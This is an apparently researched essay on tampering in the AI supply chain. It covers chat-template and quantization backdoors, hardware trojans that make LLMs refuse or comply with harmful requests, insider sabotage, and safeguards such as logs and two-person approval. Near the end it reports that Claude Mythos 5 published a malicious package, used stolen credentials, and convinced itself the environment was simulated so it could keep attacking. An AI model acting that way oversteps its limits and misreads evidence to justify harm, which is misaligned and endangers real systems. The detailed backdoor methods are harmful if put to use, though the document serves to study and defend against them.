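A small program called a chat template combines a chat model's instructions and messages into a single text, in the format the model learned in training. GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, stores the template and the weights in the same file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added a few lines to the templates of 18 models without changing the weights. If the user's message contained the words "please answer precisely", the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

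The models answered about 90% of factual questions correctly with the original template, but only 15% with the altered template and the trigger phrase. The phrase alone or the altered template alone made almost no difference. In another test, the phrase "make it production ready" caused a coding agent to add an attacker's script to a web application without telling the developer. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack.

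Attackers were using altered templates by November 2026. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They had been downloaded 2,428 times in total, though one person may have downloaded them several times. Two of the model files ended with a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer, which the attacker had added after the part that GGUF loaders read. The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file because it doesn't allow extra bytes at the end.

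The hidden program did nothing by itself. On 26 November the attacker changed both templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the program. Someone who had tested an earlier download could therefore have later installed a malicious version under the same name.

Reviewing templates may be practical because many repositories share the same ones. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates. Hugging Face could compare each template with the original developer's and have people read the ones that differ.

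### Conjunctive poisoning and altered architectures

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack divided between a configuration file and a wrapper, the script that prepares the model's prompts and formats its answers. Neither file had any effect alone. The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper and put two codes in the configuration file, one calculated from the marker and one from the wrapper's text. Each time the wrapper ran, it recalculated both codes and changed the model's answer only if both matched those in the configuration file. The changes were harmless, such as adding a banner.

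The matching worked as designed with all fifteen models the researchers tested. This is unsurprising because the wrapper acts after the model finishes its answer. In the five most recent models, the attack succeeded 91% to 100% of the time without a defence and 68% to 82% of the time when the researchers applied a scanner, a filter or partial signing.

Publishing the two files is not enough to carry out the attack, because one of the codes depends on a secret key that somebody has to supply when the program runs. The instructions for changing the answer are also in the wrapper, where a careful reader could find them. Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and its configuration, blocks the attack, but signing only the weights does not. Testers also need the whole bundle, because the model would behave normally with a different wrapper or configuration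 file.

An attacker could also alter the architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses the weights. Gu and colleagues ruled out adding a second network to detect a trigger because the customer usually chooses the architecture, but someone who distributes a finished model can change it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites DeepPayload, an attack that inserts backdoors into models already installed on mobile devices. If the attacker adds a new branch and leaves the existing weights alone, comparing those weights with the originals won't reveal the change, so the comparison has to cover the architecture too.

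### Backdoors that appear after quantization or compilation

Quantization can activate a backdoor that was absent from the original model's behaviour. In its simplest form, it rounds each weight w to the nearest point on a grid with spacing s:

Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can change a weight between those values without changing its quantized value. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then trains the misbehaviour away while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. The published model passes its tests, but quantizing it brings the misbehaviour back.

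*Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrates an attack of this kind on three models and nine types of GGUF quantization. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes another for three common quantization methods outside GGUF. Users with limited computing power are the most exposed because they are the most likely to quantize a model.

These attackers have to publish a whole model, which a cautious user might not trust. In Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, the attacker supplies only an adapter and leaves the trusted base model unchanged. Let W be the base model's weights and ΔW the adjustment that the adapter makes:

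Model in the audit: W + ΔW

Model in use: Q(W) + ΔW

The difference between the quantized and original weights is the rounding error, Q(W) − W. The base model is public, so an attacker can quantize it in advance and calculate the error. Li and colleagues trained adapters to give correct answers without the error and wrong answers to chosen kinds of request when it was present. Quantization triggers the wrong answers, so the user doesn't have to type a special phrase. For example, an adapter for moderating content could label requests about a controlled drug as unsafe during an audit and as safe once the base model was quantized. They trained with several quantization methods, and the attack also worked in configurations they had not used in training.

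Li and colleagues propose testing the adapter on the same inputs with both the original and the quantized base model, then comparing the results with the correct answers. The tester has to use the exact quantization settings planned for deployment and repeat the test whenever they change.

Compilation could cause a similar problem, because a compiler may merge or reorder a model's calculations for a particular chip, which can slightly change how the results are rounded. An attacker might be able to train a model to react to these differences. Someone who controlled the compiler could also insert a backdoor while translating a clean model, much as Thompson's compiler inserted one into the login program. Inspecting the original weights and architecture would not reveal that backdoor, so testers would have to examine the compiled model on the kind of chip that will run it.

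## Tampered chips, firmware and servers

Testing a compiled model on its intended chip shows how the two behave together, but it can't rule out a hidden circuit that activates only on a particular input. Such a circuit can make a clean model misbehave while every hash of the weights still matches. The attack is difficult because a chip's maker rarely knows which model the chip will run, and the circuit receives only numbers, without any indication of what they represent.

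### From design files to a running server

AI chip designers usually license part of the circuitry as ready-made blocks called IP cores. A foundry manufactures the chip, and other companies package it with memory, mount it on a board and build the server. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues point out in *Evil from Within* (2023) that a single rogue participant is often enough for an attack.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could alter |
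|---|---|---|
| Licensed blocks | The block's supplier | The circuit inside the block, which customers may receive in encrypted form |
| Chip design | The designer's staff, makers of design software, anyone who intercepts the files | Any circuit on the chip |
| Foundry | Foundry staff | The layout, before or during manufacture |
| Packaging | Packaging contractors | Connections between processor and memory; substituted parts |
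| Server assembly | Board and server makers and their subcontractors | Added components; firmware on the board |
| Firmware updates | Chip and server makers, anyone who steals their signing keys | The low-level software that starts and controls the hardware |
| Shipping and installation | Couriers, resellers, data-centre staff | Swapped parts; replaced firmware |

A malicious change to a chip's design reaches every copy of the chip, but the attacker has to get it right years before the chip is used. Someone with access to a warehouse can instead replace the firmware on machines bound for one known customer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency similarly intercepted network equipment in transit and installed implants before sending it on.

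A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Like a backdoor in a model, it has a trigger, such as a rare combination of values inside the chip, and a payload, such as altering a result or leaking a key. A maker's backdoor is a hidden means of access that the manufacturer designed into the chip, so the finished chip matches its design files. A firmware implant changes software stored on the device. Rewriting that software may remove the implant, but the owner of an ordinary chip can't rewrite its circuits to remove a trojan.

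Some accidental manufacturing faults produce wrong answers only for certain inputs, much as a trojan would. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) warn in *HAMLOCK* that victims could mistake a trojan's effects for a random glitch.

### Trojans in AI accelerators

Research on hardware trojans aimed at neural networks goes back at least to *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). Many designs assumed that the attacker knew the model when the chip was made. Warnecke and colleagues avoided this assumption with a trojan that does nothing until someone loads instructions into it after the chip is in use.

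Researchers added a trojan to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running on an FPGA, a chip whose owner can reconfigure its circuits. The accelerator can't hold a whole model, so it loads the weights in pieces. The trojan checks the memory address of each piece and, at chosen addresses, substitutes the attacker's weights just before the calculation. An attacker would first extract the model from a device on the market and work out which few weights to change. They could then load the new values through a software update or, for a car, during a workshop visit.

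Warnecke and colleagues used a hardware trojan in an FPGA accelerator to replace 30 weights in a traffic-sign model. The altered model classified stop signs as right-of-way signs in 78% of tests when a patch covered 6.25% of the image. Its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as the unaltered model's on that accelerator. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and added no delay. The researchers loaded the new weights by reconfiguring the FPGA, so they did not build the separate loading channel that a trojan in an ordinary chip would need.

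In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain and colleagues divided a backdoor between the model and the chip. They edited up to three neurons in an image classifier to react unusually strongly to the trigger, but left the classifier's answers correct. The altered chip detected the reaction and forced a wrong answer. Scanning the model alone would therefore not reveal a working backdoor. The paper covers custom accelerators for small devices and excludes commercial GPUs. A supplier of custom accelerators may receive the customer's model to fit it to the chip, and could then alter both.

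Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* At each token, their circuit compares up to eight pairs of values inside the model. If every pair is in the expected order, the circuit overwrites a few other values with numbers that almost never occur in normal use. Those numbers cause the edited weights to produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. The table shows how often this behaviour appeared when the prompt contained the trigger.

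| Model and planted behaviour | Trusted hardware | Altered hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B refuses ordinary requests | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Llama-2-7B refuses ordinary requests | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B complies with harmful requests | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B complies with harmful requests | 0.0% | 82.0% |

The trigger could also be a word that the model itself wrote while answering, which a filter on users' prompts would miss. This kind of trigger caused refusals more than 99% of the time. With the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, success rates for the three behaviours tested ranged from 78.2% to 96.0%.

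The figures for the circuit's size are less convincing. Amgain and colleagues report that the trojan added four look-up tables (small units of logic) to about 233,000, six one-bit memory cells to about 142,000, and 0.07% to the estimated power use. But they added it to an accelerator built for a toy model of about 260,000 weights, thousands of times smaller than any model in the attack tests. Comparing two 32-bit numbers also normally takes more than four look-up tables. The net increase may be small partly because the design software rearranged the rest of the circuit, and Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that the software's results vary between runs.

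### Could altered chips plant a behaviour during training?

The attack by Warnecke and colleagues needs a finished model. It would not let an attacker who had altered all 10,000 chips in a cluster put a particular backdoor into whatever model was trained on them. During training the weights change at every step, and what each weight does depends on the random starting point and the data, so nobody could prepare a list of replacements in advance.

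The chips could instead change the text that the model learns from. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would fit in less than two megabytes, so storage would not be a problem. Averaging updates across thousands of chips would not be a problem either, because a poisoned document counts as much as any other document in its batch, whichever chip processes it.

Recognising the text would be hard. The circuit would have to find the tokens among all the other numbers passing through it, account for how the developer's software converts words into tokens, and make the same substitution on every chip working on the same passage. A chip designer couldn't know these details years ahead, so the trojan would need later instructions from someone familiar with the training software. That person could probably edit the dataset or the program that loads it much more easily. An attack through the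 chips would have the advantage of leaving the stored data clean, so an audit of it would find nothing.

Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *FooBaR*, planted a backdoor by disturbing calculations during training, though only in small networks that read handwritten digits. Whenever a network was learning from examples of a chosen digit, they forced the output of some neurons to zero. They could then calculate images that the finished network would mistake for that digit, with success rates of 60% to 100% when they had disturbed as few as 25 neurons. The attacker must know which digit the network is processing at each moment. To do the same to a language model, the attacker would need to know what the current passage is about, which again requires recognising the text.

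An attacker who only wanted to spoil or slow training would need much less knowledge, because random errors would be enough. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 values at 1% of the training steps in two small language models. Errors in the calculations that decide which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one had little immediate effect on the model's prediction error, but caused the largest lasting damage. Errors elsewhere often raised prediction error more at first, but later training mostly repaired the damage. The models had only about 130 million weights, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown.

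Leaking a secret is also easier than planting a behaviour if the secret is short. An encryption key may be only 256 bits long, and a circuit could reveal it through tiny variations in timing or power use. But stealing a large model's weights would require a network connection and a lot of time.

A model is easiest to subvert after it has finished training, because its weights and their positions in memory stay the same until the next update. The experiments on traffic signs and refusals both relied on this.

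### Bloomberg's Supermicro story

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. Citing 17 unnamed sources, it said the altered servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro later said an outside investigator had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

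In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that an implant of roughly this kind is possible. He demonstrated a small circuit that sat on the connection between a Supermicro management controller and its memory chip and changed the firmware as the controller read it. But that doesn't show that anyone used one. A physical implant can't delete itself, and if the story was right, many companies had boards to examine, yet nobody has publicly produced one of the chips in the eight years since. Intelligence agencies might have reasons to keep such a discovery secret, but the missing hardware is substantial evidence against the story as Bloomberg reported it.

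### The H20 dispute and location checks

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches into chips would help hackers.

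The regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence, and China had a commercial reason to steer its companies towards domestic chips. Nvidia's denial is also hard to check, because a backdoor added by the maker would be in the chip's design, which outsiders can't inspect.

The Chip Security Act, the proposal that worried the regulator, was introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. As of November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The draft would allow location checks through inspections of facilities, signed statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements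 "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional location software, which fits Foster's account.

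A location signal works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying the chip's secret signing key to a computer near the server.

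Whether a location check is itself a weakness depends on its design. Inspections and signed statements add nothing to the chip. A signalling function adds code that answers outside requests. That code may contain bugs, and it discloses where a customer keeps its chips. But the function doesn't need to be able to change a calculation or switch the chip off, so Reber's objection to kill switches applies only weakly. A manufacturer that can issue signed firmware updates already has a much more powerful way to change its chips' behaviour. A publicly documented function, like Anthropic's stated restrictions, is not a compromise, though Chinese buyers might reasonably suspect that it does more than its documentation says.

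### Silent data corruption

Ordinary faulty chips have disturbed the training of large models. In silent data corruption, hardware returns a wrong result without signalling an error. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of its interruptions to silent corruption, and that Google estimated that an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

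ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, looked for the problem more systematically. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one incident every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs, close to Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure, so counts based on interrupted jobs, like Meta's, probably miss most incidents.

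To find out what such errors do, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on them and on healthy machines. The errors in a single update were at most 5.1% as large as the correct update. The prediction error during pretraining hardly changed, but the models ended up with different weights. Ordinary rounding differences have the same effect, so this isn't necessarily harmful. During fine-tuning, however, some faulty machines caused spikes in the prediction error, some of which ruined the model.

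Many faults develop with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. When the researchers repeated the calculation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug first.

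A saboteur could design a trojan to make occasional random errors. Engineers who eventually traced the errors to the chip would probably conclude that it was worn out and replace it.

### Bit flips and management firmware

Attackers can also cause errors in healthy hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The attack reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%.

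Three attacks disclosed in 2026 corrupt the tables that control which program can use which part of the GPU's memory. One of them, GeForge, produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Another, GPUBreach, also exploits flaws in the GPU's driver to take over the whole computer. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) notes that it works even when the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, is switched on.

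All of these attacks exploit an accidental weakness in chips that nobody tampered with before delivery. The attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU, which is most plausible where cloud customers share one. The affected cards also use a different type of memory from the chips in large training clusters. Google paid the discoverers of GPUBreach $600, which Heise's *GPUBreach* interprets as a sign that the company doesn't consider the attack very dangerous.

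Exploiting flaws in server management is probably more practical. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, firmware that many server makers use for this controller. The flaw let an attacker take control without a password, and three months later the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it among flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In September 2025 the security company Binarly described ways to get malicious firmware past the checks on some Supermicro controllers.

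An intruder who can install firmware on this controller can do much of what Bloomberg's alleged chip would have allowed, without bribing anyone at a factory. Reinstalling the server's operating system would not remove the malicious firmware, because the controller stores it separately.

### How to inspect hardware

The most direct way to look for a trojan is to strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. This destroys the chip, so a clean result applies only to the chip inspected. Warnecke and colleagues consider this method infeasible in practice, because the inspector would have to find a few malicious parts in an enormous, unfamiliar circuit.

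The task is much easier for a designer who suspects the foundry, because the designer can compare the photographs with the original layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes across chips from four manufacturing generations. All three missed changes were in the newest generation, which was still far older than the process used for current AI chips. The comparison can't reveal a trojan inserted by the designer or the supplier of a licensed block, because the original layout also contains it.

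Inspectors can check a chip without damaging it by comparing its power use or timing with that of a chip known to be clean. But healthy chips also differ slightly from one another, and a small trojan's effect may fall within that variation. Amgain and colleagues called the *HAMLOCK* trojan undetectable for this reason, but they did not test any hardware detection method on it. In their later study of language models, they ran 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs through a simulation of the altered circuit without activating the payload, but again made no physical measurements of power or timing.

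An inspector can also run the same model on the suspect chip and on trusted hardware and compare the answers. This works only if a test input contains the trigger, and there may be no trusted chip if the designer altered them all. Warnecke and colleagues suggest changing the order in which the weights reach the chip, so that their trojan would replace the wrong ones. That might stop the attack without revealing the trojan.

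Redundant computation is the most developed method, because companies already need it to catch accidental faults. Training software already performs some calculations twice to save memory. Lei and colleagues built a system that checks whether both results match, and reruns other suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It slowed training by 0.86% and detected all eight machines with known faults, while the manufacturer's tests detected two.

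Zheng and colleagues compare different machines instead. They split the cluster in half, give both halves the same data and look for the first point where the results differ. This only works if training produces exactly the same result each time, which they achieved with no measurable loss of speed.

Both methods would catch a clumsy trojan but were not designed to catch a careful one. If a trojan always makes the same change to the same calculation, repeating the calculation on that chip will give the same wrong answer. Comparing results from two machines would expose one altered chip among clean ones, but not a whole shipment with the same alteration. A developer could compare against another manufacturer's chips, but these round their results differently, so the developer would have to tolerate small differences, and a trojan might keep its changes that small. A signed attestation from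 the chip would not prove that the chip is clean, because an attacker who controls the circuitry may also control what it signs.

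## Insiders, and AI systems that help to build AI

An employee who works on training already has the access that outsiders try to get through web comments, stolen tokens or altered chips. An insider can write poisoned examples designed to pass the company's filters, and Banerjee and Aarne think that private post-training data probably gets less scrutiny than text from the web. Insiders can also weaken a filter by replacing it with a less accurate one or by corrupting the data used to train it. They can change the code that trains the company's models, and an employee who approves other people's changes can let a malicious one through.

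Access to the data after filtering is especially useful to an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker must supply a thousand times as much of it. If 250 poisoned documents had to reach the model, an outsider would need to get 250,000 into the raw data, but an insider who could edit the filtered dataset would need to add only 250.

### The ByteDance intern

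In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a doctoral student interning there, and later sued. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that Tian tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with the allocation of resources. ByteDance says the tampering disrupted research in its commercialisation technology team but did not affect official projects or other business.

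Posts on Chinese social media claimed that a trainee had planted malicious code in a cluster of GPUs, caused up to $10 million in damage, and attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless", as Fortune (2024) reported. ByteDance denied rumours that it had lost millions of dollars and that thousands of GPUs were affected, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. ByteDance asked the court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, though the amount claimed does not establish how much damage was done.

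A Beijing court accepted the case, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. It is unclear how the case ended, so the details remain one side's allegations. Meanwhile, Xu (2024) reported in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award* that a paper Tian had co-authored at ByteDance won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

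If ByteDance's account is right, this was sabotage by someone with a grievance, and it continued into a second month. That is some evidence against Banerjee and Aarne's view that sabotage is fairly easy to notice. They were writing about finished models, whose benchmark scores can be compared. Research experiments often fail for innocent reasons, so failures caused by a saboteur would not stand out.

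### Executives

The people who run a company may be able to get around the rules that restrain other employees. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They think the temptation to misuse these powers would be greatest if a company's systems suddenly became much more capable.

But an executive would normally need help, and large teams are bad at keeping secrets. If each person who knows of a plot independently has a 95% chance of staying silent, the secret survives about 60% of the time with ten people (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% of the time with fifty.

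Real conspirators don't decide independently, because they choose one another and share the consequences of exposure. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a precedent. Its engine software reduced emissions when it detected an official test, and the company kept this secret for years, until outside researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road. Some of an executive's helpers might not know they were part of a conspiracy, since adding a dataset to a training run is ordinary work. An executive who could give the job to AI agents would need fewer human accomplices, so the objection weakens as companies automate more of their research.

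Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the argument as being that a capable backdoor would be difficult to insert without detection, and that few people would have a self-interested reason to cause a catastrophe. The paper calls this reasoning unsatisfying. I think the point about difficulty is stronger than the point about motive, because someone who wanted a secretly loyal model would be seeking power, not catastrophe, and people with grievances sometimes act against their own interests.

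### Supplier, tool or insider?

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put Claude's share of production code at more than 80%.

AI can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of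 Claude rated how automated it was.

A model that rates its own contribution could overstate or understate it, so an outside check would help. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported one in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors, so readers can't check the conclusions.

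An AI system that does this much work can have three different roles in the supply chain, each with its own safeguards.

| Role | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A model writes examples that a later model learns from | Inspect the data and record which model wrote it |
| Tool | An engineer asks for a piece of code and reads it before using it | Review and test the code |
| Insider | An agent with access to company systems decides how to complete a task and does it | Limit its permissions, log its actions and require approval |

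A developer can use one model for coding, agentic work and generating data on the same day. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 heavily for all three, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 has no outside users who might notice a fault.

An AI agent that works with little supervision is most usefully described as an "insider", because the danger comes from its access. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can record everything an agent does and retrain it, which it can't do with an employee. The threat of prison also doesn't deter an agent. A flaw in a model is present in every copy the company runs, whereas one employee's dishonesty reveals little about the others.

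### Thompson's compiler and successor models

Thompson's compiler inserted his changes into each new version of itself, even when the source code was clean. A model that helps to train its successor could do something similar, and the successor could do the same to the next model.

The analogy with Thompson's compiler works best for training data. Developers can't identify a model's traits from its weights, and the experiments on subliminal learning showed that they may not be able to identify them from the text it generates either. The analogy works less well for code, because Thompson could delete his additions from the source once the binary preserved them. Training code written by a model is itself source code, so a backdoor stays in it, and a reviewer with enough time to read the code could find it.

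A compromised model is also much less reliable than a compromised compiler at copying hidden changes into its successor. The compiler inserts the same instructions every time, while anything the model adds to its successor's training data has to have an effect despite trillions of tokens from other sources, and that effect has to last through post-training.

Thompson's compiler code recognised two particular programs, and would have failed if somebody had rewritten them thoroughly enough. But a capable model might recognise its successor's training even after engineers changed the method, and adjust its tampering accordingly.

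### The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

In 2026 a Claude model, Mythos 5, attacked the real software supply chain during a security test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, first described the attack. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

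The model found a document that told the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI under that name, as an attacker might do with a package name that a coding model had invented. It needed an email address to open an account, but the first email providers it tried required a phone number. After failing to find money to pay for one, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

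The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into its database.

The model initially reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the model had received false information.

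Anthropic revised that view in September, after rerunning parts of the test with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown individual results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model was misaligned in that it interpreted evidence so as to justify continuing and was reckless about harm. The company found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

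In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they may behave better on real systems than these figures suggest.

### Tampering with a successor

The Mythos 5 incident did not affect the training of any model. The test ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and the model was trying to complete its assigned task. To tamper deliberately with a successor, a model would need an aim for that successor, an opportunity to influence its training, and a way to keep developers from noticing.

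Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its April report on Claude Mythos Preview both consider two ways a model that helps to build AI could compromise later systems. It could leave backdoors in code for a later misaligned model to use, or it could poison a later model's training data. METR (2026) reviewed a related report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting arguments weak.

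The August report rates the overall risk from misalignment as low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic had seen no evidence of covert misalignment and argued that its models probably couldn't misbehave seriously without leaving evidence. The lack of evidence is therefore reassuring only to the extent that this argument holds. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic failed to notice its models breaking into real systems until a disclosure by OpenAI prompted a review of past tests.

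Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as the four it has disclosed. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that secretly altered a dataset inside the company.

The evidence of accidents is better. Zvi notes that the report excludes careless code and honest mistakes from its analysis of misalignment, but later discloses that Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources once ran unmonitored. When models write most of a company's code, an ordinary bug in that code could damage a successor model without any sabotage.

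### Two-person approval, separated duties and logs

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author accepts it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changing datasets and filters and for deploying models. An insider then has to recruit or deceive a colleague. But the attacker in October's LiteLLM breach satisfied such a rule by using two stolen tokens, and could have removed it with a third. Approvals therefore need to come from people rather than accounts, and no one acting alone, including an executive, should be able to turn off the requirement.

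If one copy of Claude writes a change and another copy approves it, the two may share a flaw. A person or another company's model would be a more independent reviewer, though people can read only a small part of what agents produce. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, only about 50 of which reach a human reviewer.

Separating duties means that no employee controls every stage. One team might filter spam while another looks for hidden messages, so that neither knows how to get poisoned data past the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this slows the work and may produce worse filters. It also concentrates knowledge among the few people who oversee all the stages, which is a problem if they are the ones who might tamper with the data.

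A tamper-evident log records who changed what, in a form that reveals later edits. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If an insider alters an old log entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company has to keep copies of recent hashes where that person can't reach them, or use storage that nobody can overwrite. The log gives investigators a reliable list of who to question and which models to retest, but it doesn't prevent tampering, and it would record a malicious change by an authorised employee as an authorised change.

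Anthropic set out non-binding plans for several of these safeguards in October 2024, under its Responsible Scaling Policy. They included approval by more than one person, mandatory review of production code, central logs and a programme for detecting insider threats. Anthropic said the approval rule was meant to stop people stealing weights, though code review also makes tampering harder. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. It was then preparing to apply that standard to more dangerous models. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the exclusion may no longer apply.

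## Detecting tampering in a trained model

Approvals and logs protect a model while a company is building it. If they fail, or if the model came from someone else, the company can still try to catch tampering by examining the finished model. How well that works depends on what the examiner has access to.

| What the examiner has | What they can try | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Conversations and test prompts | Nobody can try every possible trigger |
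| The weights | Reconstructing a trigger, analysing the weights, reading internal activity | An attacker who knows the method can adapt to it |
| The weights and a clean reference model | Comparing the two models' weights and answers | A trustworthy reference often doesn't exist |
| The training data | Searching the data for the trigger or payload | Harmful data can look harmless |

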